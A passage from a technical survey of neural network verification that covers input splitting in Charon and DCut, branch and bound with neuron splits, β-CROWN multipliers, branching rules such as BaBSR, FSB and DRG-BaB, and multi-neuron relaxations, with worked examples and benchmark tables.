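3. Try to prove the property with that abstraction.
4. If the proof fails, use the point again to choose a cut, and repeat the procedure on both boxes.

In one example, both inputs of a network range from 0.3 to 0.7. Zonotopes fail to verify the whole square, so Charon cuts the first input at 0.5. The left half can then be verified without further cuts. On the right half, Charon cuts the second input at 0.42, then verifies the lower part with intervals and the upper part with zonotopes.

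No obvious rule says which abstraction or cut is best, so Charon learns a policy. The policy considers only four numbers:

- the distance from the centre of the box to the best point
- the margin at that point
- the size of the gradient there
- the average width of the input ranges

The policy multiplies these by a matrix of learned weights and uses the results to choose the abstraction and the cut. It cuts either the widest input or the one with the most influence by ReluVal's measure. It places the cut at the centre of the box, at the best point, or somewhere between the two.

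Gradient descent cannot train this policy, because a small change in the weights may have no effect or may switch Charon to a different abstraction. Anderson and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the weights tried so far and uses the model to choose the next ones. This method suits problems where each trial is slow. Each trial ran the verifier on 12 ACAS Xu properties, and the score was the total running time, counting any property still unsolved after 700 seconds as 1,400 seconds.

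### Almost a counterexample

As described so far, Charon might never stop. If the property is false but the search keeps missing the counterexample, Charon continues splitting the box that contains it without ever proving or refuting the property.

Anderson and colleagues solve this by stopping at any input whose margin is at most δ, a small positive number that the user picks. The abstraction's error shrinks with the boxes, so eventually each box is so small that the point the search returns has either a margin of at most δ or a margin large enough for the abstraction to prove the whole box safe. This argument requires every cut to shrink the box's diameter by at least a fixed proportion, and the width of the computed output range to shrink in proportion to the box.

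The result is a weaker form of completeness called δ-completeness. Charon either proves the property or returns an input that violates it or comes within δ of doing so. Its proofs are as reliable as before, but an input reported as a violation may narrowly satisfy the property. For example, Property A requires the first output to be at most 1. At x = y = 1 the margin is 0, so Charon would report this input for any δ, although the property holds there.

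The guarantee gives little indication of running time. Halving one of 784 equal ranges reduces the diameter of the box by only about 0.05%, so a proof that required small boxes would never finish in practice.

### What Charon's results show about the policy

The tests used 602 robustness problems on seven networks that classify handwritten digits or small colour photographs. Six networks were fully connected and one was convolutional. As in Yang and colleagues' tests, only pixels above a certain brightness could change, so fewer inputs varied than the image size suggests. This makes the problems easier for input splitting. Each tool had 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem.

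Charon solved 59.7% more problems than AI², an earlier tool that never splits the input region, when AI² could use up to 64 zonotopes at once, and 84.7% more when AI² used a single zonotope. AI² cannot refute a property, so some of Charon's lead comes from problems it solved by finding counterexamples.

ReluVal and Reluplex did not support the convolutional network, so they were compared with Charon on the other 585 problems. Charon solved every problem that ReluVal solved and 2.6 times as many in total. It solved 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Charon found 123 counterexamples, while Reluplex found one. ReluVal tested midpoints, which had worked well with five inputs but found no counterexamples on images.

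To measure the effect of the learned policy, Anderson and colleagues compared Charon with ReluVal on problems where the property was true. ReluVal solved between 35% and 70% of the problems that Charon solved. They conclude that learning the policy is useful, but the comparison does not isolate the policy's effect. ReluVal uses symbolic intervals and Charon uses intervals and zonotopes, so some or all of the difference could come from the abstraction. They did not run ReluVal's splitting rule inside Charon because Charon's software does not support symbolic intervals. Running Charon with a simple fixed rule, such as always halving the widest input, would have been more informative. The results show that a policy trained on five-input networks can work on image networks.

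*Learning to Split* (2025) uses a better design to test a policy trained by reinforcement learning to make neuron splits. It runs the policy and the fixed rules in the same verifier, Marabou, and starts each with the same three splits.

### Why halving the inputs never proves property A

All these methods cut parallel to the axes, and on the running network no number of such cuts proves property A if the verifier relies on bounds alone. On the box where x and y both lie in [1 − h, 1], y − x runs from −h to h. The upper line for h2 is (y − x + h)/2, so the first output is at most (x + y + h)/2. The highest value of this bound is

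1 + h/2.

Repeatedly halving both input ranges gives 3/2, 5/4, 9/8, 17/16 and so on, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Each round proves the property on three of the four new squares and leaves the one in the corner. After ten rounds, that corner square covers less than a millionth of the original square, and the property remains unproved.

Hjort and Rezine make the same point with unequal cuts. If x lies in [1 − 1/2^n, 1] and y in [a, 1], where a is less than 1, the upper bound is

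1 + (1 − a)/((1 − a)·2^n + 1).

Their printed formula is missing a term, so it has 1 where the first (1 − a) should be. Both versions always exceed 1, so their conclusion is still correct.

The cuts fail because the real output equals 1 at x = y = 1, which leaves no room for the bound to overestimate. The slightly weaker property "at most 1.1" is easy to prove. The corner square passes once h is 1/8, where the bound is 1.0625, and the whole proof takes ten squares.

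ReluVal's monotonicity shortcut could also prove property A. The derivative of the first output with respect to each input lies in [0, 1], so the output is highest at x = y = 1, where it equals 1. This works only if the verifier accepts a derivative of zero, but ReluVal's description requires the derivative to be always positive or always negative. In a larger network, an output will often rise with an input in one part of the box and fall in another, so the shortcut would not apply to the whole box.

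### Cutting along a neuron's symbolic bound

The difficulty lies along the line x = y, where h2 changes state. A single cut along this line would make h2 stable on both sides, but it leaves two triangles, and symbolic bounds are easiest to evaluate over boxes. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, solves this by changing the coordinates. For property A, the new coordinates are

- x′ = (y − x)/√2
- y′ = (x + y)/√2

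The cut now runs along x′ = 0. On the active side, an LP solver finds that x′ lies in [0, √2/2] and y′ in [0, √2]. This box contains the whole triangle, but it also includes points outside the original square, such as x = 1/2 and y = 3/2. The first output equals y on this side, so its upper bound is still 3/2.

DCut then returns to the original coordinates and records that h2 is active. The first output is x + (y − x) = y, which is at most 1. On the inactive side, it is x, which is also at most 1, so one cut is enough to prove the property.

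A neuron in a later layer may have different lower and upper symbolic bounds, so a cut can produce three subproblems. In the first, the lower bound is at least 0 and the neuron must be active. In the second, the upper bound is at most 0 and the neuron must be inactive. The third covers the inputs in between, where the neuron may still be unstable. The full procedure is:

1. Bound every neuron in the new coordinates and again in the old ones, and keep the tightest interval found so far for each.
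2. If the output bounds prove the property, stop. Otherwise, test a single input on the real network.
3. Score the unstable neurons by their bounds and weights, and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Form the subproblems, and use an LP solver to discard the impossible ones and find a box in new coordinates for each of the others.
5. Repeat on each subproblem.

The LPs stay small, like VeriNet's, because they contain only the inputs and the cuts made so far. However, the procedure may never stop, because the third subproblem does not necessarily make any neuron stable. Progress depends on how tight the symbolic bounds are and which neurons DCut chooses.

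### Fewer splits but more time

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on ACAS Xu. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 94% of all cases, including every case of property 3 and 86% of those of property 1. They report a reduction of up to two orders of magnitude. For one network, ReluVal proved property 3 with about 33,000 subproblems and DCut with 64. For property 1 on another network, ReluVal needed 621,592 subproblems and DCut needed 17,532.

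DCut was nevertheless faster in only 12% of cases, because solving LPs takes longer than halving a range. It still finished 91% of cases in under ten seconds, averaging 0.69 seconds on those, and the slowest case took 146 seconds. DCut's average number of successive cuts was lower than ReluVal's in 87% of cases for property 3 but only 23% for property 1.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut only with ReluVal, to isolate the effect of the new cuts. But DCut also uses Neurify's linear relaxation, which is tighter than the constant bounds that ReluVal gives to unstable neurons, so some of the reduction in subproblems may come from the relaxation. Testing a version of ReluVal with Neurify's relaxation and ordinary cuts would show how much. The comparison also does not show whether DCut can compete with current verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou. Hjort and Rezine suggest combining their cuts with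 these tools in future work.

LayerSAR, an earlier tool described in *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2022), used similar cuts but avoided the termination problem. It always chooses a neuron from the first layer that still has unstable ones. All the neurons in earlier layers are stable, so the chosen neuron's pre-activation is an exact linear expression in the inputs and there is no third subproblem. Each cut settles at least one neuron on both sides, so an ACAS Xu network never needs more than 300 successive cuts. Yin and colleagues report that on ACAS Xu, LayerSAR was on average at least 114 times faster than Neurify but only 2.1 times faster than nnenum, the closest in speed of the six rival tools they tested on that benchmark.

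## Splitting neurons

DCut and LayerSAR cut the input region along the line where a neuron changes state. A verifier can get the same effect without reshaping the region by creating two subproblems for an unstable neuron. It assumes that the neuron's pre-activation is at least 0 in one and at most 0 in the other, then bounds the margin again in each. These assumptions are called split constraints. Most verifiers for image networks work this way because an image has too many inputs to cut one by one.

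### Two cases prove property A

Property A requires the first output of the running network, h1 + h2, to be at most 1. Neither better slopes nor smaller boxes proved it. Splitting h2, the only unstable neuron, gives the same two cases as DCut's cut, without the change of coordinates. The output is y when h2 is active and x when it is inactive. Neither exceeds 1, so property A holds. In each case h2 is linear and needs no relaxation, so the spurious counterexample at x = y = 1 disappears.

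Branch and bound repeats this step for larger networks:

1. Take an unsettled subproblem, starting with the original problem.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it passes, this subproblem is proved.
3. If it fails, run the real network on the candidate input that comes with the bound, and stop if it is a counterexample.
4. Choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems. Each keeps all the earlier split constraints and adds one.

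Fukuda and colleagues give a small example with two inputs, where the output plus 2.5 must be positive. The first bound is −2.7, and its candidate counterexample is spurious. Splitting one neuron gives two subproblems with bounds of −2.52 and −2.65, and both candidates are spurious. Splitting each subproblem again gives four. Two have positive bounds (0.23 and 0.24) and are proved, and one has a bound of −0.75 and would need another split. The last has a bound of −2 and a genuine counterexample, so the search ends. The first split hardly changed the bound, but the next splits raised it by more than 2.7 in two of the four subproblems.

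If time runs out, the lowest bound among the remaining subproblems is still a valid lower bound on the margin, and it is usually tighter than the one the verifier had at the start.

### Why the splitting must end

Henriksen and Lomuscio sketch a proof that this procedure is complete for ReLU networks. Each split makes one neuron linear in both subproblems. In a network with N neurons, the whole network is linear after N successive splits, so its bounds are exact. There are at most 2^N fully split subproblems, so the procedure must finish. Halving the inputs doesn't guarantee this, since a corner square remained after every round of cuts in the earlier example.

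For an ACAS Xu network, 2^N is 2^300, so the theorem gives no useful bound on running time. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding errors sometimes leave VeriNet without an answer even after it has split every neuron, and it then reports "underflow".

The proof also requires the bounds to take the split constraints into account. VeriNet does this by passing the constraints to an LP solver. The fast bounds that run on graphics processors did not take them into account at first.

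### Adding the constraint to the bound

The expression h1 − h3 + 2·h2 shows what goes wrong. It equals |x − y|, so its true minimum is 0. When h2 is active, the expression becomes

x − y + 2(y − x) = y − x.

This is never negative if y is at least x. But back-substitution ends by taking the minimum over the whole input box, which is −1 at x = 1 and y = 0, a corner that violates the split constraint. The inactive case gives x − y, which also has a lower bound of −1. No unstable neurons remain, so the verifier cannot split further and never reaches an answer.

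Here the split even makes the bound worse, since the bound is 0 before the split with a relaxation slope of 1/2. A verifier can keep the earlier bound, which remains valid in both subproblems. Akinwande and colleagues explain that this happens because linear bounds treat each neuron independently, so a constraint on one neuron does not carry over to the rest of the calculation.

β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, solves this with a multiplier β for each split constraint. In the active case, it subtracts β(y − x) from the expression:

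(y − x) − β(y − x) = (1 − β)(y − x).

For any input that satisfies the constraint, y − x is at least 0, so subtracting a non-negative multiple of it can only lower the expression. The result is still a valid lower bound for those inputs, and the verifier can safely minimise it over the whole box. The minimum is

lower bound = −|1 − β|.

With β = 0 this is the old bound of −1. Gradient ascent raises β until it reaches 1, where the bound is 0, the true minimum. In the inactive case, y − x is at most 0, so β-CROWN adds β(y − x) instead, and β = 1 again gives a bound of 0.

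In a deeper network, back-substitution adds the term −βz or +βz when it reaches a split neuron, then continues towards the inputs. Each gradient step updates the multipliers and the relaxation slopes together, then resets any negative β to 0. Every non-negative β gives a sound bound, so the ascent can stop at any time. If the slopes and the hidden neurons' intervals stay fixed, the bound is concave in the multipliers, so any local maximum is a global maximum.

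Like the slopes, the multipliers correspond to weights in the dual of an LP. Wang and colleagues prove that the best slopes and multipliers together give the same bound as an LP solver that uses all the split constraints, again for fixed intervals.

The multipliers also expose subproblems that contain no inputs at all. Suppose the network had another neuron with pre-activation x − y − 0.5. It cannot be active together with h2, because y would have to be at least x and also at least 0.5 below it. If both constraints have the same multiplier β, β-CROWN subtracts

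β(y − x) + β(x − y − 0.5) = −0.5β,

which raises the bound by 0.5β. Since β has no upper limit, the bound can rise as far as one likes, and the verifier can discard the subproblem. Plain CROWN has no way to notice the contradiction. Branch and bound with CROWN therefore needs an LP solver to be complete, whereas with β-CROWN it does not.

### What the multipliers gained

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on 100 problems for each of three networks that classify colour photographs, with a limit of one hour per problem. The table gives the average time in seconds and the average number of branches (subproblems). BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which neuron to split. The α-CROWN row gives results for the verifier by Xu and colleagues, which leaves out the split constraints when it computes bounds.

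| Verifier | Base: time | Base: branches | Wide: time | Wide: branches | Deep: time | Deep: branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver, BaBSR | 2,368 | 1,021 | 2,871 | 813 | 2,751 | 401 |
| α-CROWN | 695 | 119,523 | 496 | 80,520 | 106 | 2,455 |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 118 | 217,691 | 6.1 | 205 |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 78 | 116,913 | 5.7 | 41 |

Comparing α-CROWN with β-CROWN under BaBSR comes closest to isolating the effect of the multipliers. On the Deep network, the number of branches fell by a factor of 12 and the time by a factor of 17, as one would expect from tighter bounds. On Base and Wide, β-CROWN was three to four times faster even though it went through more branches. It spent about 0.4 milliseconds on each Base branch, compared with 5.8 for α-CROWN, so much of that speedup must come from faster processing. The α-CROWN figures are also the ones its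 own developers had published, so the hardware may have differed. (Branch counts are hard to compare in any case, because a faster verifier gets through more branches before it times out.)

A second experiment shows how much splitting adds to a single round of bounds. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, CROWN alone proved robustness for 15.8% of 1,000 images. β-CROWN with splitting proved it for 72.7%, in about 7 seconds per image. The network mislabelled the image or attacks found a counterexample in all but 73.2% of cases, so only 0.5% of the images remained undecided. A network for colour photographs, trained on adversarial examples, was harder to verify. Splitting raised the share proved robust from 21.5% to 46.5%, but attacks showed that at most 65% could be robust, so almost a fifth of the images remained undecided.

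These results date from 2021. The multipliers are now a standard part of α,β-CROWN.

### Ranking neurons by influence or by error

If a split barely tightens the bounds, the verifier has two problems about as hard as the original. Twenty rounds of such splits can produce about a million subproblems, so the choice of neuron matters a great deal.

Neurify uses gradients to estimate how strongly each unstable neuron's pre-activation affects the output, as ReluVal did for inputs, and splits the most influential neuron first. An LP solver then checks each half. If neither half allows a violation, Neurify has proved the property. Otherwise, the solver returns an input, and Neurify runs the real network on it.

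In their 2018 evaluation of Neurify, Wang and colleagues measured what the splits contributed on a convolutional digit network with 4,804 ReLU neurons. These are the numbers of images, out of 100, that remained unsettled after an hour:

| Largest change per pixel | Linear relaxation alone | With neuron splits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 |
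| 15 | 100 | 80 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 |

The extra cases at 10 and above are probably counterexamples rather than proofs, since Neurify proved almost nothing at these sizes in Henriksen and Lomuscio's later tests.

Wang and colleagues also compared neuron splits with input splits by adding Neurify's relaxation to ReluVal. On three fully connected digit networks, this relaxation alone let ReluVal settle 15% more cases on average. They credit neuron splits with settling up to 65% more cases, because input splitting still timed out when the allowed input changes were large.

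On ACAS Xu, Neurify took about 5.4 hours in total for the fifteen properties that had taken ReluVal 49 hours. The largest network tested steers a car and has 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLU neurons. Neurify checked whether the steering angle would always change by less than 30 degrees when the pixels changed. It proved this for five of ten images when each pixel could change by up to 1, and timed out on the other five. When each pixel could change by up to 8, it found a counterexample for all ten images.

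A large gradient does not guarantee a useful split, however. A neuron whose pre-activation lies in [−0.001, 5] may influence the output strongly, but its upper line is never more than 0.001 above the ReLU, so splitting it removes almost no error. VeriNet avoids this mistake because its error matrix already records how much error each neuron's relaxation adds to each output. For a neuron h, Henriksen and Lomuscio define the impact score as

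score = k × (error that lowers the right class's bound) + (sum of errors that raise the wrong classes' bounds),

where k is the number of wrong classes that the bounds have not yet ruled out, and the sum covers only those classes. The factor k is there because raising the right class's lower bound helps against every wrong class at once. Suppose three wrong classes remain. A neuron that lowers the right class's bound by 0.3 scores 0.9, while one that raises a single wrong class's bound by 0.4 scores only 0.4.

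The score can still overstate the benefit of splitting a neuron, because it adds up errors that may cancel. In the running example, the errors from h2 cancel when VeriNet subtracts the two outputs, so the bound on the difference is exact and splitting h2 could not improve it. However, h2 still scores 1/2 if the second output belongs to the wrong class.

Henriksen and Lomuscio report that Neurify finishes splitting neurons in one layer before it moves to the next, while VeriNet can split a neuron in any layer. They think this difference explains much of VeriNet's lead on robust images. Splitting a neuron in a late layer also saves computation, because VeriNet only has to recompute the layers after it.

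### Trying out splits in advance

A verifier could also use strong branching, a technique from integer programming that computes the bounds for both halves of every possible split and then makes the split with the best results. But in a network with 2,000 unstable neurons, choosing a single split would take 4,000 bound calculations.

BaBSR, the rule by Bunel and colleagues, replaces those calculations with a quick estimate. It scores each unstable neuron by estimating how far a split would raise the lower bound on the margin, using the bounds and biases the verifier already has. Bunel and colleagues found that it picks neurons much better than the rules in Reluplex and Neurify.

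Filtered smart branching (FSB), from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), combines the two ideas. The verifier uses BaBSR's scores to shortlist candidate splits, then computes bounds for both halves of each one with a fast method. In the β-CROWN experiment above, replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced the number of branches by 59% on Base, 46% on Wide and 80% on Deep. The time fell by 48%, 34% and 7%, respectively. Most Deep problems needed so few splits that choosing them better saved little time.

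In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test two splits in a row, since a split may help only after the next one. For each of 10 to 15 candidate neurons, the verifier makes the split, uses its usual rule to choose a second neuron in each half, and computes bounds for the resulting subproblems. It then undoes these trial splits and makes the candidate split that scored best. This takes many bound calculations, so the verifier does it only for the first five levels or rounds of splitting, when a bad choice affects every later subproblem. FSB amounts to the same procedure with a depth of one, applied at every split.

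In Marabou, the score depends on how many unstable neurons become stable. If a neurons become stable in one half and b in the other, the score is

a × b / (a + b + 1).

A split that stabilises nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while one that stabilises five in each scores about 2.3. The formula scores balanced splits higher because a proof has to cover both halves, and the harder half usually takes most of the time.

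Trial splits can also yield facts about the whole problem, even if the verifier never makes those splits. For example, a neuron that is active in both halves of a trial split is active everywhere. This is true of h4 = ReLU(s) from the section on gradient ascent, where s is the second output of the running network. With a slope of 1/2 for h2, h4 looked unstable. In a trial split of h2, s equals 0.75(y − x) + 0.1 in the active half and 0.25(x − y) + 0.1 in the inactive half. Both are at least 0.1 under their split constraints, so h4 is stable.

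Marabou uses this shortcut, but Davis and colleagues left it out of α,β-CROWN. They consider it unsound there, because CROWN's choice of slope can loosen a bound when a neuron's interval shrinks. This seems too strict. A looser bound is still valid, so a neuron whose lower bound is positive in both halves must be active, whichever method computed the bounds. CROWN does lose the guarantee that the new bounds are at least as tight as the old ones.

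Lookahead helped most on hard problems. In Marabou with BaBSR, it raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 on a benchmark about patterns of neuron activity. With Marabou's own rule, it raised the number from 82 to 94 on networks used in computer systems. On digit networks the differences were small, and in two cases lookahead solved slightly fewer problems. Lookahead increased the time for one easy problem from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, nearly all of it spent on trial splits, but reduced the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

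The gains in α,β-CROWN were smaller. Lookahead solved 619 problems and FSB 617, with average times 4% to 22% shorter. One round of lookahead solved as many problems as five or ten, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the first split.

### Activation functions without a kink

The obvious place to split a ReLU neuron is 0, because the function is linear on each side, but sigmoid and tanh have no such point. If the pre-activation lies in [1, 4], splitting at 0 leaves the interval unchanged.

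VeriNet splits these neurons at the point where the curve is halfway between its values at the two ends of the input interval. For tanh on [−1, 2], that point is about 0.10, well to the left of the interval's midpoint, because the curve is nearly flat towards the right end.

Splitting makes such a neuron's relaxation tighter but never exact. For tanh on [−1, 1], the area between the curve and the best upper line is 0.11. Splitting at 0 and using the best upper line for each half reduces the total area to 0.08. More splits reduce it further, but it never reaches zero, so the 2^N argument does not apply. VeriNet is sound but not complete for these networks.

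GenBaB, the method in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), extends splitting to arbitrary non-linear operations. It can split at any point and handles operations with several inputs or outputs, such as the multiplications inside a transformer. It computes bounds with existing linear methods and splits only when those bounds can't determine whether the property holds. Choosing a good split point for every neuron during the search would be slow, so GenBaB optimises these points in advance and stores them in tables, according to Li and colleagues.

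### Splitting where the bound fails

BaBSR estimates the average benefit of a split over the whole subproblem. In March 2026, Li and colleagues proposed looking at the single input where the proof fails instead. Their method, DRG-BaB, treats branch and bound as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement: each spurious counterexample shows which part of the relaxation to repair. DRG stands for "directional relaxation gap". For each subproblem that the bounds leave unsettled, the method works as follows:

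1. Take the linear lower bound on the margin and read off its worst corner.
2. Run the real network at that corner, and stop if the property fails there.
3. For every unstable neuron, find the pre-activation at that corner and measure the gap between the neuron's upper line and the ReLU.
4. Multiply the gap by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound, and split the neuron with the highest product. Neurons with a positive coefficient score zero.

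Neurons with positive coefficients score zero because gradient ascent can already adjust their lower lines. If a neuron's coefficient is negative, its upper line stays fixed until a split narrows the interval.

The running network is consistent with this division between splitting neurons and adjusting slopes. For property A, the lower bound on the margin is (1 − x − y)/2, which is lowest at x = y = 1. The real margin there is 0, which satisfies the property, so the counterexample is spurious. At that corner, the pre-activation of h2 is 0, its upper line is at 1/2 and its coefficient is −1, so its score is 1/2. Splitting h2 proves the property. For property B, h2 has a positive coefficient and a score of 0, and adjusting the slope to 0.25 was enough for a proof.

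Li and colleagues illustrate the choice with two neurons of equal weight. One has a pre-activation in [−2, 18] and the other in [−4, 4]. At the worst corner:

- The wide neuron's pre-activation is 8. Its upper line is 0.9 × 8 + 1.8 = 9, which gives a gap of 1.
- The narrow neuron's pre-activation is 0. Its upper line is 0.5 × 0 + 2 = 2, which gives a gap of 2.

DRG-BaB therefore splits the narrow neuron, while a rule that favours wide intervals would split the wide one. But the example does not show that the worst corner is needed, because VeriNet's errors would lead to the same choice. These errors record the largest gap for each neuron, which always occurs at 0 and is 1.8 for the wide neuron and 2 for the narrow one.

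### Failed attacks and the network's own gradient

A verifier could also look for the guiding point with an LP solver or a gradient attack, but Li and colleagues reject both. An LP solver would find the exact minimum of the relaxed margin, but it runs on the CPU and would delay a GPU that is bounding thousands of subproblems at once. A failed attack returns an input that satisfies the property, so in their view it provides no violating witness and no guidance on where to split.

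Charon, by contrast, uses the best point from a failed attack to decide where to cut. Its results were good, although they did not isolate the effect of this choice. The argument against using such points is also incomplete, because an input can satisfy the property in the real network and still violate it in the relaxation. Suppose an attack on property A starts at x = 0.8 and y = 0.3. Only x affects the output there, so the attack stops at x = 1 and y = 0.3, where the real margin is 0. The relaxed margin is (1 − 1.3)/2 = −0.15, so the point is still a witness, but a weaker one, because the gap at h2 is 0.15 instead of the 0.5 at the worst corner. Li and colleagues did not test a version that uses such points.

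They tested whether the network's gradient could replace the coefficients of the bound. They expected the gradient to do badly because it describes the real network, while the aim is to repair the relaxation. It is also zero for any neuron that is inactive at the chosen point, even if that neuron's upper line causes the failure. Computing it takes an extra pass through the network, whereas the coefficients are already available.

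The table compares the full method with three variants, on two of the networks for colour photographs. The figures are average branches and, in brackets, average seconds:

| Measure of influence | Where it measures the gap | Deep | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of the bound | Worst corner | 8 (7.1) | 52,884 (30.9) |
| Coefficients of the bound | Centre of the input box | 11 (7.5) | 79,847 (45.1) |
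| Coefficients of the bound | No location (upper line's value at 0) | 11,385 (14.9) | 96,097 (55.2) |
| Network's own gradient | Worst corner | 310,939 (212.1) | 695,209 (398.0) |

The network's own gradient was by far the worst guide for choosing which neurons to split. Using the worst corner mattered less than you would expect from the method's motivation, since using the centre of the box worked almost as well on Deep. On Wide, the centre needed 51% more branches on average than the worst corner, but the median was 4 for both, so a few hard problems account for the difference.

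Ignoring the lower lines made a clearer difference. Li and colleagues compared DRG-BaB with a version that also counts the gap below the ReLU for neurons with positive coefficients. Across the three photograph networks, DRG-BaB needed fewer branches on 124 problems, more on one, and the same number on 167. On Base, it took 2,939 seconds in total, compared with 9,965 for the other version.

### How DRG-BaB compares with older rules

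Li and colleagues built DRG-BaB into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR, their main baseline, and with FSB. The averages were:

| Network | BaBSR: branches | DRG-BaB: branches | FSB: branches | BaBSR: seconds | DRG-BaB: seconds | FSB: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
| Photographs, Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.2 | 30.9 | 19.6 |
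| Photographs, Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.7 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
| Digits | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

DRG-BaB beat BaBSR on Deep and Base but did worse on Wide and on the digits. Most digit problems needed no splits, so the choice of neuron hardly mattered. On Wide, DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the problems, but a few very large searches raised its average. It also timed out on 4% of the Wide problems, compared with 3% for BaBSR.

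FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and had the shortest average time on three. Li and colleagues treat it as a reference point rather than a competitor, because it tests splits in advance and uses more memory. But FSB is the obvious comparison for someone choosing a rule today, since Davis and colleagues describe it as the best rule already available in α,β-CROWN. DRG-BaB's median time was 11% to 32% shorter than FSB's on every network. DRG-BaB saves a little time on typical problems, while FSB does better on the hard ones, which take up most of the computing time.

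## Tightening bounds without more splits

Tighter bounds within each subproblem reduce the number of subproblems, as does a good splitting rule. If a verifier proves a subproblem ten levels of splitting earlier, it can avoid more than a thousand others. Sources of tighter bounds that need no split include the property itself, relations between neurons and the results of earlier computations. Using any of them takes extra computation, sometimes more than the splits would have.

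### Assuming that the property fails

A proof only has to rule out violations, so a verifier can assume one exists and work out where it would have to be. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces DeepSRGR, a tool based on this idea. It takes the part of the relaxation that violates the property and tries to shrink it until it is empty. This part is called the "spurious region" because, if the property is true, it contains only spurious counterexamples.

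Their example has two inputs, p and q, in [−1, 1] and two neurons, v = ReLU(p − q) and w = ReLU(p + q + 2.5). The property is that w always exceeds v. One iteration works like this:

1. DeepPoly bounds the neurons. Only v is unstable, with a pre-activation in [−2, 2]. Its upper line gives w − v ≥ 0.5p + 1.5q + 1.5, which can be as low as −0.5, so the proof fails.
2. The tool assumes a violation, w ≤ v. This is possible only if 0.5p + 1.5q + 1.5 ≤ 0, or p + 3q ≤ −3.
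3. An LP solver finds the lowest and highest values of each input and each unstable pre-activation under this constraint. They are [−1, 0] for p, [−1, −2/3] for q and [−1/3, 1] for p − q.
4. DeepPoly runs again with these intervals. The upper line for v is now 0.75(p − q) + 0.25, so w − v ≥ 0.25p + 1.75q + 2.25, which is at least 0.25.

The bound of 0.25 applies only to the small box, but no violation could occur outside it, so the property is proved. If the result were still negative, the tool would repeat the steps with the new intervals. For a classifier, it handles each wrong class separately, starting with the one that looks easiest to rule out. Each class it rules out adds a constraint for the next.

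On the running network, this makes progress only when the property has slack, meaning a gap between its limit and the true maximum output. The weaker version of property A, that the first output is at most 1.1, has a slack of 0.1 because the true maximum is 1. If y − x lies in [−r, r], the upper line for h2 bounds the output by (x + y + r)/2. A violation therefore requires x + y to exceed 2.2 − r, which narrows the range of y − x to [−(r − 0.2), r − 0.2]. Each round thus reduces r by twice the slack. Four rounds lower the bound from 1.5 to 1.4, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1, which proves the property, whereas halving the inputs took ten squares. Property A itself has no slack, so the intervals never shrink and it still needs a split.

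On seven fully connected networks for handwritten digits, with three images each, DeepSRGR certified pixel changes about 10% to 38% larger than DeepPoly could. In a second test, on four of the networks with pixel changes chosen to be hard for them, it proved 127 of 200 properties, compared with 72 for DeepPoly. The LPs made it slow. The average time ranged from 13 minutes on a network with 300 hidden neurons to two and a half hours on one with 1,800, and the slowest case took 17 hours. The tool also ignores rounding errors, so its proofs are guaranteed only for exact arithmetic.

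When verification fails, the remaining boxes must still contain every counterexample, so their total volume limits the share of inputs that the network can get wrong. On ACAS Xu networks, Yang and colleagues found that this limit was less than a tenth of DeepPoly's in more than three quarters of cases.

### Constraining several neurons together

DeepSRGR still relaxes each neuron separately, so the convex relaxation barrier applies to each of its rounds. Multi-neuron relaxations get past the barrier with linear constraints on several neurons at once.

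The DeepPoly example from the section on bounds shows what such a constraint adds. Its first two neurons are a = ReLU(p + q) and b = ReLU(p − q), with p and q in [−1, 1]. Their separate upper lines add up to p + 2, which allows a + b to reach 3. But a is largest at p = q = 1, where b is 0. A joint constraint captures this:

a + b ≤ p + 1.

We can check this with the four combinations of states. The sum a + b is 2p if both neurons are active, p + q if only a is, p − q if only b is, and 0 if neither is. None exceeds p + 1, so a + b is at most 2, and this bound is exact.

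Finding such constraints for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation, because k neurons have up to 2^k combinations of states and a layer contains many groups. In May 2026, Shmuel and Katz proposed computing them for only two or three neurons at a time. They reason that a neuron worth splitting probably has a poor relaxation, so their method scores the unstable neurons with an adapted splitting rule. It then takes the top-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

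For each chosen neuron, the method takes the ReLU's output minus a multiple of its pre-activation. It combines these terms with weights of −1, 0 or 1, bounds each combination in every pair or triple of neuron states, and keeps the loosest bound. Two neurons give 4 useful sets of weights, three give 20 and four would give 72. An LP solver then tightens the other neurons' intervals using the new constraints, while also assuming the property is violated, as DeepSRGR does. In the worked example, eight joint constraints raise the lower bound on the output from −0.15 to 0.1. Covering all the unstable neurons takes twelve constraints and gives the same bound.

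They compared three versions of Marabou on digit networks with a variety of activation functions, allowing almost four hours per problem. The leaky ReLU is a variant that lets a fraction of each negative value through. The numbers solved were:

| Activation functions | Problems | DeepPoly alone | Partial version | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
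| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
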